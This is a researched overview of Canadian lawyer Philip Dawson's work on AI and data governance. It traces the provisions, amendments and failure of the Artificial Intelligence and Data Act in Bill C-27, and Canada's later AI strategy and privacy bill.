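# Philip Dawson on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and Bill C-27

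## Who Philip Dawson is and what Bill C-27 proposed

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that combined three acts, two on privacy and one on artificial intelligence. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022, according to *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) gives the official summary of the bill. Part 1 would have replaced the existing federal privacy rules for business with a Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from certain decisions of the Privacy Commissioner and to impose penalties. Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated AI in the private sector, chiefly by requiring measures against harm and biased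 output from "high-impact" systems. The House of Commons passed the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it never became law.

Philip (Phil) Dawson is a Canadian lawyer and public policy adviser. He studied law and politics at McGill University and the London School of Economics, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Philip Dawson*. By 2019 he was working on public policy at Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI software for businesses. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio co-founded the company in 2016. In November 2019 Dawson moderated a session on data governance at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Equitable data governance that empowers the public* (2019).

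Also in 2019, the Standards Council of Canada, a Crown corporation, set up the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. Dawson co-chaired it for the private sector with Anil Arora, Canada's Chief Statistician. He was a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy in 2020–2021. By mid-2021 he was senior policy counsel at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing a certification programme for AI systems. The collaborative expanded to cover AI as well as data in 2023, while Bill C-27 was before Parliament. The AI Governance Tracker, a third-party website, lists Dawson as a co-chair of the expanded collaborative, with Arora and the policy specialist Ashley Casovan.

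His international posts are harder to date. While at Element AI, he joined the expert group on data and AI governance at UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, lists him in its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. Its undated page, *Philip Dawson*, describes him as an independent consultant, but other profiles describe him as head of AI policy at Armilla AI. He was at Armilla by the time the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) listed him as a contributor from the company.

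Armilla sells assessments of AI systems and insurance for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Dawson*, so it benefits when customers, insurers or the law require independent testing. This is relevant when reading, for example, his undated answers on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Philip Dawson*, where he urges companies to require independent risk assessments of the generative AI products they buy. But Dawson was already recommending third-party assessment in April 2020, when his employer sold AI software, so his opinion did not necessarily come from his job at Armilla.

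*Phil Dawson*, a speaker page from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relates directly to the bill's subject. It lists him in a session on new obligations for AI under privacy reform at the association's 2023 Canadian symposium. The page gives the session's title but not what he said. His earlier writing on Canadian policy is much more detailed.

### Data trusts

The contents page of the Association for Progressive Communications' *Global Information Society Watch 2019* (2019), part of an annual series on technology and rights, credits a chapter to Dawson and his colleague Grace Abuhamad. The chapter's web version, *Towards data governance that empowers the public* (2019), credits only Element AI. The company was already interested in the subject, and in March 2019 it had announced a white paper on data trusts written with the British innovation foundation Nesta (Element AI,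 2019).

Dawson and Abuhamad started from the premise that consent fails. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy targeted advertisements in the 2016 US election using data that an academic project had collected from up to 87 million Facebook profiles. Companies also infer sensitive facts that people never supplied, and they buy data from brokers. Nobody can realistically follow all this when agreeing to terms.

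One remedy proposed at the time was to make large platforms "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those a doctor owes a patient. Dawson and Abuhamad doubted that this would change much, since platforms also owe loyalty to shareholders and the two duties would conflict. They saw more promise in the data trust, which puts a separate party between people and the companies that want their data.

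A trust begins when someone, the settlor, places an asset or rights in an asset under the control of a trustee. A charter sets the trust's purpose and terms. The trustee must manage the asset for the beneficiaries and has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their interests first. In a data trust, the asset is people's pooled rights over their personal data. The trustee decides or negotiates who may use the data and on what conditions, and takes legal action when someone breaks those conditions. In the version that the scholars Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed, the trustee gains bargaining power as more people join, and could withdraw everyone's data together from a company that abused it.

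Canada's government had a narrower use in mind for data trusts. Its Digital Charter of May 2019 mentioned them as a possible way to share data for research in areas such as health and clean technology. A discussion paper on privacy reform went further and suggested that organisations might process de-identified data without consent if a data trust managed it, with a prohibition on re-identifying people. Dawson and Abuhamad were particularly interested in this idea but acknowledged obstacles. It was unclear whether property law or contract law would let people pool rights in personal data. Data trusts would also need a new profession of trustees, some standard features and rules on liability for misuse. They thought Quebec's Civil Code might help because under it no settlor, trustee or beneficiary owns a trust's assets. They called for more investment in data trusts and for research on how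 public institutions should oversee them.

Part 1 of Bill C-27 later took a different approach to data sharing. Andy Fillmore, parliamentary secretary to the innovation minister, told the Commons on 28 November 2022 that it would let companies disclose de-identified data to specified public bodies, such as hospitals and universities, if the purpose was socially beneficial (openparliament.ca). The safeguards he described were conditions on the disclosure itself.

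By then Dawson had already applied the trust model to the pandemic. His article *COVID-19 tracking data should be managed the way data trusts are* (2020) appeared in the Canadian magazine Policy Options on 20 April, when governments were considering contact-tracing apps. China, Israel, Singapore and South Korea were using camera footage, phone data or card payments to trace infections. Dawson accepted that the fears behind such measures were real, but he worried that tracking systems built in an emergency would still be used to monitor the population after it ended. Bengio had proposed an app that would use anonymised information to warn people of their infection risk, with a non-governmental data trust controlling the data. Dawson wanted policymakers to consider the same arrangement for pandemic technology more broadly.

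In Dawson's design, the trust would be a legal entity run by a board of trustees. The board would set the terms on which public and private bodies could use the data, and could revoke access or sue if they broke those terms. Dawson listed nine principles for the trust's charter. Limits on rights had to be temporary, necessary and proportionate. With support from third-party assessors, the trust could publish audit reports on whether the resulting tools worked and complied with the rules. People could file complaints if the trust's actions harmed their rights, including through an algorithm trained on its data. The charter would also require the trust to wind down after the crisis and could require it to delete some of the data.

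Because time was short, Dawson looked to existing institutions to set up the trust, including Statistics Canada, the Standards Council of Canada, public health agencies, partner organisations from Indigenous communities and similar provincial bodies. He had ties to two of them. The Standards Council had founded the collaborative he co-chaired with Arora, who headed Statistics Canada. The article disclosed his role in the collaborative and Bengio's tie to Element AI.

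The proposal's trustees would owe their duty to the public interest, whereas those in the 2019 chapter answered to the people who had pooled their rights. Dawson himself called the proposed body a "data-trust-like structure". He wanted it to be independent of government but suggested that public agencies establish it, so its independence would depend heavily on its board. He proposed a board of data governance experts, health authorities, emergency personnel and civil society groups. The following month he returned to government use of the data in *4 rules to stop governments misusing COVID-19 tech after the crisis* (2020), a World Economic Forum article on what should happen once the emergency receded.

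### Standards alongside the law

Dawson's slides of 8 July 2020, *Responsible Innovation*, are in places little more than a list of federal programmes. He listed four items under "enabling policy environment": the government's rules on its own automated decisions, reform of private-sector privacy law, the Digital Charter, and priority for data governance standards. Other slides cover research money, innovation funds and a fast visa route for skilled workers. He identifies no problem in the text and asks nothing of anyone, so the slides show which policies he chose to present but little about how he judged them.

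His position on standards is clearer in the Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, published around the end of June 2021. More than 220 people contributed to it. The roadmap defines a standard as an agreed set of rules or characteristics for an activity or its results. Conformity assessment determines whether a product, service or system meets a standard. Standards may be voluntary, but a regulation can give them legal force by referring to them.

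Dawson and his co-chair, Arora, present the problem as one of coordination in their signed opening message. Data come from more sources than before and move constantly, so organisations need a common language for sharing them. They describe standards as an agile way to adapt laws built on general principles to particular sectors and technologies, and promise that the collaborative will keep working with policymakers on public trust, privacy and security. The message is better evidence of Dawson's views than the roadmap's 35 recommendations, which are a consensus of the participants and, as the Standards Council notes, do not necessarily reflect any individual's views.

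The privacy half of Bill C-27 also made use of standards. Fillmore told the Commons that companies could draw up codes of practice for the Privacy Commissioner to approve, or join recognised certification schemes and so lower their risk of enforcement.

### Impact assessments

At the Carr Center, Dawson worked on algorithmic impact assessments, which governments were starting to build into AI rules. These are structured reviews of whom an AI system could harm, how, and what would reduce the harm. Dawson wrote *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2021) with Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In the paper, published on 21 October 2021, they warned that unclear scope and methods could lead such reviews to perpetuate the harms the reviews were supposed to prevent. The digital rights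 organisation Access Now commissioned an expanded version, *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, which came out in October 2022.

They worry that developers will have a reason to play down the danger if they decide which of their own systems count as high-risk. Most guidance reserves full assessments for high-risk systems, so a system wrongly rated as lower-risk escapes scrutiny.

Nonnecke and Dawson's test case was Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and applies to government services. It requires officials to complete a questionnaire before they develop an automated system. The answers produce a score for the system's likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. Systems with higher scores must meet stricter requirements, such as peer review, human intervention in decisions and a meaningful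 explanation to the person affected. Nonnecke and Dawson wrote that departments had completed and published few assessments since the directive took effect in 2020, and that critics faulted the government for not enforcing it. They compared this to a problem familiar to large technology companies, which is that people don't use a compliance tool properly until it has institutional support, money and expertise behind it.

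They also doubted that privacy assessments could serve the same purpose. The European version applies mainly where a system uses personal data, so it can miss AI that controls critical infrastructure. It focuses more on individuals than on groups, and organisations do not have to publish it.

Human rights impact assessments are broader than technical reviews. A technical review might measure bias in a facial recognition model, while a human rights review would also examine whether people will stay away from a demonstration because the cameras might misidentify them. The timing of an assessment also matters. Facebook commissioned its assessment of the genocide in Myanmar after the event, and scholars criticised it for missing the most serious harms. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had more than 50 proposed digital tools for a "smart city" district assessed before the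 project received final approval. Experts and local residents took part, but the final report never became public and the company eventually abandoned the project. Nonnecke and Dawson accepted that reviews on this scale would cost too much for smaller projects, and suggested lighter ones matched to the risk.

Their recommendations were mainly for lawmakers, governments and standards bodies:

- Laws that require large platforms to assess risk should cover human rights, and should make the platforms disclose what they did about the risks.
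- Where companies assess themselves, monitoring after release should trigger an independent assessment or audit in certain cases, and people affected should have a clear way to report harm.
- Independent assessors should include people with proven human rights expertise.
- Governments should help civil society groups take part in writing standards, for instance by paying for travel.

The expanded report appeared four months after Bill C-27 was introduced. It examines draft European laws in detail but does not discuss AIDA, so its recommendations cannot be treated as a judgment of the Canadian bill.

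Nonnecke and Dawson warned that a certification label could create false trust, that an assessor might certify a system that had failed some criteria, and that qualified assessors were expensive and hard to find. They nevertheless singled out the Responsible AI Institute's programme as promising. Dawson had been the institute's senior policy counsel in 2021, but the report's author line gives only his Harvard fellowship.

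## The duties on high-impact systems and what was left to regulations

Dawson appears to have published no assessment of AIDA's clauses. To compare his many statements about AI governance in general with the bill, readers need to know what the clauses would have required and how much they left to regulations that had not yet been written.

The core of AIDA was the set of duties in sections 6 to 12. Most of them fell on the person "responsible" for an AI system, which meant anyone who, in interprovincial or international trade, designed or developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. According to the *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the federal cabinet, formally the Governor in Council, would have made most of the regulations setting out the details. The minister would have made those on matters such as records, publication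 and notices.

The duties were aimed at harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property or economic loss. Biased output meant content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that put a person at a disadvantage, without justification, on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability. Cabinet could make regulations on what counted as justification.

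In the 2022 text, the duties divided as follows between the act and later regulations:

| Section | Fixed in the act | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone who uses anonymized data in AI work must have measures for anonymizing and managing it | What the measures must contain |
| 7 | The person responsible must assess whether a system is high-impact | The criteria for "high-impact" and the way to assess it |
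| 8 | For a high-impact system, they must have measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm and biased output | What the measures must contain |
| 9 | They must monitor compliance with those measures and how well they work | How to monitor |
| 10 | Anyone doing regulated AI work must keep general records of these measures and of the reasons for the section 7 assessment | Details of the records, and any additional ones |
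| 11 | Whoever offers or operates a high-impact system must publish a plain-language description of its use, its output and the mitigation measures | Timing, manner and any further content |
| 12 | The person responsible must notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system causes or is likely to cause material harm | The meaning of "material harm" and details of the notice |

The gap in section 7 mattered most, because sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 applied only to high-impact systems. The act defined these as systems that met criteria in regulations, but no regulations existed. In the Commons in March 2023, Green MP Elizabeth May complained of tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca).

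Section 7 also let companies classify their own systems. Nonnecke and Dawson had warned in 2021 that developers who do this have a reason to play down the danger, though they were not writing about AIDA. As a check, the minister could order a company to hand over the reasons for its assessment, and could order an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules.

### A résumé-screening tool

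Under the 2022 text, a company selling employers a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés could not have completed the assessment in section 7, because there were no criteria to apply. It would therefore not have known whether most of the other duties applied to it.

If the regulations did cover the tool, the company could have started on sections 8 and 9 by itself. For example, it could have compared the scores the tool gave to men and women with similar experience, and repeated the comparison after release. This would have been sensible, but the company could not have known whether it was enough, because its measures had to follow the regulations. It could also have kept a general record of what it did and why.

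Section 11 came closest to a duty the company could carry out from the text alone. The act listed the main contents of the description, so the company could have said that the tool ranks applicants for recruiters and explained what the scores mean and how it reduces bias. Section 12 would have been harder to follow. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects may suffer harm in the form of lost income, but the act gave no test for when such a loss became "material".

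The company would probably have had regulations explaining these duties before it had to meet them. Cabinet would have decided when each provision came into force, and the government planned to write the first regulations before then.

Breaking any of sections 6 to 12 would have been an offence. According to Charland and colleagues, a company convicted on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, faced a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue in the previous financial year, whichever was greater. For this company, with revenue of C$500 million, the maximum would have been C$15 million. On summary conviction, a simpler procedure, the maximum was the greater of C$5 million and 2% of revenue, which would have been C$10 million for this company. The percentages applied to all of the company's revenue, not just its sales of the tool. A company could defend itself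 by showing due diligence.

Administrative monetary penalties were a separate scheme, meant to encourage compliance rather than to punish. The act left the amounts and the list of breaches subject to a penalty to regulations, so nobody can calculate what the résumé company might have owed. The authorities could have pursued a breach as an offence or through an administrative penalty, but not both.

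The heaviest fines were for separate offences in sections 38 and 39. It was a crime to build or use an AI system with personal information that one knew or believed to come from an offence. It was also a crime to release a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about whether it was, if the harm or damage then occurred. A third offence covered intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. The maximum fine was the greater of C$25 million and 5% of revenue, and individuals could go to prison. These offences needed hardly any regulations to make sense, but they would seldom have applied to a company whose hiring tool was biased through carelessness.

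### Two years of rule-making

The government described its plan for the regulations in the companion document to AIDA. Burns, Gittens and colleagues, writing for the law firm Bennett Jones, summarise the timetable after royal assent, the last step in passing a Canadian law:

- six months of consultation on what the regulations should cover
- twelve months to draft them
- three months of consultation on the draft
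- three months before the first regulations came into force

That adds up to 24 months, so Burns and colleagues expected AIDA to take effect no sooner than 2025. The government intended to keep evaluating and revising the rules with companies and other interested groups after that.

### The November 2023 amendments

On 28 November 2023, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the Commons industry committee a long set of proposed amendments. In the accompanying letter and guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged that the public and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) combines the old and new wording in one document, which makes the changes easier to trace.

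The amendments put a list of high-impact uses in the act itself. It covered employment decisions, access to services, certain uses of biometric data, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, decisions by courts and administrative bodies, and policing. A system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses was on the list. The résumé company would now have known that its system was high-impact, since the employment class named recruitment and hiring. Cabinet could still add, change or delete classes by regulation, after considering factors such as the severity of the possible harm and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

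The new text also divided the duties by role. Before first releasing the tool, the résumé company would have had to assess its possible adverse impacts, set up measures against harm and bias, and test whether those measures worked. It would also have had to ensure that the tool was reliable, build in any human oversight features the regulations required, and give a manual to the tool's operator, which might be the employer that bought it. The operator would have had to mitigate risks, test its own measures, keep people overseeing the tool and take feedback from users. It would also have become responsible for the public description.

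Instead of notifying the minister of material harm, an operator would have had to investigate when it had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm. If it confirmed the harm, or found that its safeguards were failing to reduce a risk of serious harm, it would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and stop the system until it had better safeguards. The department's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, so it is unclear whether even widespread bias in a hiring tool would have triggered a report.

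General-purpose systems, which developers design for many uses in many fields, had their own duties. These were largely the same as those for high-impact systems, with two additions. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had to make their best efforts to let the public identify the output as AI-generated. They also needed a qualified third party to assess their compliance before release. The amended text did not require such an assessment for high-impact systems, although regulations could have added it. For those systems, the Commissioner could order an independent audit only on reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to.

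Despite this extra detail, much still depended on regulations. Seven of the eight items on the résumé company's pre-release checklist referred to regulations, either directly or through another section. The eighth required the company to test its mitigation measures, and regulations would have governed those measures. The fines did not change, so the company's maximum remained C$15 million.

### Should cabinet have written the rules?

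Teresa Scassa, research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, had raised this problem at a privacy conference in May 2023, six months before the amendments. LaCasse (2023), in *AI governance, regulation top of mind at IAPP CPS 2023*, reports that she compared AIDA to Mad Libs, the fill-in-the-blanks story game, because the government of the day would fill in the blanks in the law without Parliament's input. Scassa also rejected the claim that this made the law agile, saying "there's nothing particularly agile about leaving things to regulation" because regulations take time to enact. She wanted the bill to prohibit certain dangerous activities in precise terms, and wanted a set of principles to shape the regulations.

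Barry Sookman (2023), a Canadian technology lawyer, objected in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that even with the amendments, regulations would still establish all the key obligations and the act gave no principles to guide them. He thought the factors that cabinet had to consider before changing the list of high-impact uses would do little to constrain it. The factors also omitted the effects on trade and innovation, and compatibility with the laws of Canada's trading partners.

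The government wanted to leave details to regulations because it expected AI and the methods for managing its risks to keep changing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada noted that Canadian laws on dangerous goods and hazardous products also use lists that regulations can update. Regulations could treat a policing system differently from a medical one. The department gave the example of watermarking, which embeds a detectable mark in AI-generated content. The technique was still in development, and the department planned to update the requirements as it improved. Champagne also argued against delay, saying that AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada for many more years if Parliament failed to act.

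Scassa was right that regulations are slow, and the government's own plan allowed two years for the first set. But amending an act of Parliament can take even longer. AIDA spent more than two and a half years in Parliament, and Stevenson and da Mota note in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that it died without producing a single enforceable rule. So there was good reason to leave something like the technical standard for watermarks to regulations.

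This is a much weaker reason for leaving out the principles. Parliament could have written into the act that a company's precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and let regulations specify the tests. The department did promise something similar in its guide, saying that a low-risk use within a listed class would need minimal mitigation. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that the guide had no legal effect. The amended act told companies to fit their internal accountability policies to their size and risks, but the main duties on sellers and operators of high-impact systems had no equivalent rule. The Chamber also complained that AIDA's list was materially broader than the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, and would therefore cover far more low-risk uses. It wanted Parliament to define the high-impact uses much more precisely and let regulations add to them only where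 necessary.

In the 2022 text, the minister held the main enforcement powers and could choose whether to appoint a commissioner. Some critics saw a conflict of interest because the minister's department was also responsible for promoting economic development. The amendments would have let the Commissioner carry out audits, enter business premises and test systems, but the Commissioner would still have been an official of that department. Only the minister could order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system.

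### Dawson's general statements

Dawson came closest to discussing these duties in public in his 2023 IAPP session, at the same conference where Scassa spoke. The session's title, "I Demand an Explanation: Exploring New Obligations for AI Under Privacy Reform", may refer to Part 1 of Bill C-27, on privacy, rather than to AIDA, because Part 1 would have given people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. LaCasse reported a general feeling among the speakers that AIDA left more questions than answers, but did not quote Dawson, so that opinion cannot be attributed to him.

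Dawson had spoken about AI regulation at greater length when he was policy lead at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in a training talk for federal public servants in the Canada School of Public Service's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here Series* (2022). The school published the talk on 12 July 2022, less than a month after the government introduced the bill. The recording seems to be older, since he refers to a British white paper expected in early 2022.

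In the talk, Dawson said that writing AI principles was in some ways "the easy part". Governments had produced plenty of them and now had to turn them into effective regulation. He said the EU planned to use technical standards for this. In certain cases, a high-risk system that met an international standard would be presumed to comply with the EU's law, although work on many of the standards had only just begun. He also described Britain's investment in standards, testing and pilot programmes as important groundwork for regulation.

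Unlike the EU's law, neither version of AIDA gave a company legal credit for meeting a standard or holding a certificate, though regulations might have done so. Canada was nevertheless preparing for certification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), written for the standards collaborative that Dawson co-chaired, describes a pilot by the Standards Council of Canada and the Responsible AI Institute. In its first stage, one assessment body would check one AI developer or user against a draft international standard for managing AI and against the federal government's own impact assessment. If the résumé company had earned a certificate this way, it might have used it as evidence of due diligence, but the certificate would not have settled whether it complied with AIDA.

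Dawson's undated answers for MIT Sloan Management Review are about companies' own "responsible AI" programmes. They do not mention AIDA, but several concern problems that its duties would have addressed. Asked whether mature programmes minimise AI failures, he neither agreed nor disagreed. He wrote that companies had invested in policies and training, but that many projects failed in development or risked causing harm after release because they were tested superficially. The 2022 version of AIDA would have required companies to assess and monitor risks, but did not expressly require tests. The 2023 version did, which addressed the problem he described more directly. How thorough the tests had to be would have depended largely on the regulations and on how the Commissioner enforced them.

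He also worried about AI that companies buy from others. He agreed that responsible AI programmes help to manage the risks, but often only after a company has put the tool into use. Many companies did not assess products, or the models inside them, before buying. The amended AIDA would have closed only part of this gap. An employer that operated the résumé tool would have had to check the seller's compliance only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the seller had not met a requirement. The employer would have had to test its own safeguards regardless, but the act did not expressly require it to do so before buying.

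Dawson called for independent assessment of generative AI and for methods that test a product in many realistic situations, because its reliability depends on how it is used and whom it affects. The amendments would have required an independent assessment of a general-purpose model before its release. But if the résumé company had built its tool on such a model, that assessment would not necessarily have covered how the finished tool treated job applicants.

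Dawson strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation. He cited the growing market for tools that de-identify data, test models and monitor them, and argued that responsible AI helps companies bring products to market faster. That growth shows there is money in helping companies manage AI risks, which is also his employer's business. It is much weaker evidence about whether the companies that pay for these tools innovate more or less as a result, and Dawson gave no figures on how quickly they release products. He also did not address a problem particular to AIDA. A company planning a new hiring tool in 2023 would have had to design it before it could know what the regulations required.

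## How the bill failed and what Dawson proposes for AI oversight

On 24 April 2023 the Commons approved Bill C-27 at second reading in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on the bill. The first was on 26 September 2023, five months after the vote, and the last was on 26 September 2024.

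At the first meeting, Champagne described amendments he was willing to make but didn't provide their wording. Two days later, the committee voted to make him produce it. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), by the law firm Gowling WLG, shows that he supplied the privacy amendments on 20 October and the AIDA amendments on 28 November. The committee was already hearing witnesses by then. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked, "How will a witness testify if we can't see the legal wording?", according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*.

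The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in April 2024 and stalled over the privacy tribunal. A Conservative amendment would have removed the tribunal and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) also opposed the tribunal because he did not want political appointees to overrule the Commissioner.

The committee set the bill aside at the end of May and returned to it in September. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 26 September show that members were still on clause 2, which contained the new privacy act. At the same meeting they argued about a clean-technology fund and electric-vehicle batteries. The committee never reached AIDA. Gowling WLG counted 11 amendments considered by November, while Masse put the total at more than 240.

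On 21 November the committee confirmed that it would set the bill aside until at least February 2025. Prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, stopped the bill on 6 January, before the committee could resume its work.

### Explanations for the delay

Prorogation was the immediate cause, but it stopped the bill only because Parliament had not passed it in two and a half years. The politicians blamed each other for the delay. In September 2024 Champagne said the opposition parties had done everything they could to slow the bill for more than a year. Perkins responded with a motion in which he accused Champagne of leaving the bill waiting for a year before second reading. He also accused Liberal members of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block changes the Privacy Commissioner had recommended.

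Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, denied that there was a filibuster but acknowledged an "impasse" over the tribunal, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Perkins withdrew his motion, and the committee settled for a letter asking Champagne to be more careful in public. The official dates support only part of Perkins's complaint. Second-reading debate began in November 2022, less than five months after the bill's introduction, but the vote came five months later.

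Masse blamed the decision to put privacy and AI in one bill. On 10 December 2024 he moved to let the committee split it into two, one containing the privacy act and tribunal and the other AIDA. He said in his speech that he had asked Champagne to do this in 2022 (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2024). The Conservatives had proposed three separate bills in June 2023, according to openparliament.ca. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also favoured a split, since businesses mostly wanted the privacy part passed quickly but found the AI part more complicated. The Liberals defended a single approach to both subjects.

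The committee never voted on AIDA's clauses because they were bundled with the privacy act and had to wait behind it. But splitting the bill as Masse proposed would have left the tribunal in the privacy bill, where the dispute over it would have continued. A separate AIDA might still have failed. In September, Masse had doubted that Parliament had enough time left to pass it.

Academic critics put more weight on consultation. In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, eleven days after prorogation, Attard-Frost (2025) argued that the government had developed AIDA mostly in private with selected industry representatives, and that its amendments came too late to make up for this. The Canadian Labour Congress had asked for a new approach based on human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations had warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had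 not consulted First Nations while drafting the act.

Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, report that the government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. They cite the researcher Andrew Clement, who counted more than 300 later invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, only nine of them with civil society. In their view, failings like this delayed the act so much that it died.

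In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, Scassa later told MPs that the lack of consultation meant AIDA took industry, academics and civil society by surprise. She said the government did not explain its approach until it released the companion document nine months later. Misconceptions about the bill then made it hard to move forward. The timing was also unlucky, because the bill was not designed for generative AI, which reached the public in November 2022.

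These criticisms help explain why AIDA had few defenders and needed extensive amendments, but they explain less about the 2024 standstill, when the committee was arguing about who should impose privacy penalties.

### The "AI for All" strategy and Bill C-36

Attard-Frost expected the next election to bring in a Conservative government with a lighter approach to AI, but the Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney, and Evan Solomon became minister for AI. In September 2025, Solomon promised a "refreshed" AI strategy by the end of the year and a task force of about 20 people, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025).

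The Government of Canada consulted the public from 1 to 31 October. It asked about AI adoption, the growth of Canadian AI companies, computing infrastructure, and public trust, skills and safety. Task force members consulted their own networks on particular themes, such as research and talent, according to ISED's web page *AI Strategy Task Force*.

Scassa told MPs that the consultation lacked a road map of the legal reforms Canada needed. She pointed out that Canada already regulated AI in many ways, including through privacy law, human rights commissions and the rules on automated decisions in government. But many of the measures were voluntary, lacked oversight and were hard to find. She cited a KPMG survey in which 92% of Canadians believed the country had no AI regulation. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules and hear people's concerns.

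The strategy, "AI for All", came out in June 2026, about half a year late. It spreads safeguards over several laws instead of reviving AIDA. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that within two weeks the government had released the strategy and introduced a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media.

Critics in Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* objected that companies would apparently not have to follow the strategy's certification, watermarking and other assurance measures. The government would also have no legal duty to publish the audits or decisions from its safety investigations. The critics thought AIDA, despite its flaws, had set some clear requirements. That gives AIDA too much credit for clarity, since it left most of the detail to regulations, but its duties would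 have been binding.

The privacy bill, C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the privacy law for business. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) adds that the bill includes rights against automated decision-making and fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, but is unlikely to take effect until about 2030.

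The government plans a digital regulator for both privacy and online safety, which some experts have praised and others are concerned about, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). This regulator, rather than the Privacy Commissioner, would enforce the new law, so the dispute over the Commissioner's powers that held up Bill C-27 could easily return.

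Telecompaper's *Canada plans new legislation to update privacy law for digital economy* calls Bill C-36 a key part of the AI strategy. But a privacy law can only partly replace AIDA. Nonnecke and Dawson had pointed out, when discussing privacy assessments, that AI can do harm without using personal data.

Dawson appears to have said nothing in public about the end of Bill C-27, the task force, the strategy or Bill C-36. His main argument in 2026 is about insurance, and he does not apply it to Canada.

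### How insurance could make AI safer

Dawson and Wahl (2026) set out the argument in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published on Armilla's website on 13 February. They were responding to a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation. The paper treats private insurance as an alternative way to govern AI.

An evaluator gathers evidence by testing an AI system and examining how the company manages it. The evidence may also include certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An underwriter uses this evidence to decide whether to cover the company, what to exclude, which precautions to require and how much to charge. Dawson and Wahl write that insurers base underwriting on evidence, not intention. A company with better evidence can get better terms, so its managers have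 a financial reason to reduce the risk.

Companies may need this cover because major insurers began exploring AI exclusions in their ordinary liability policies in late 2025, according to Buckley's *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that many businesses also refuse to work with suppliers without proof of insurance.

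At an event held by Mozilla Ventures, one of Armilla's investors, Dawson criticized most assessments for checking whether a company has the right processes rather than whether its AI performs acceptably. Armilla AI's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* (2026) also reports him saying that insurers had rejected companies' applications because their governance and monitoring were inadequate, not because their models were inherently unsafe.

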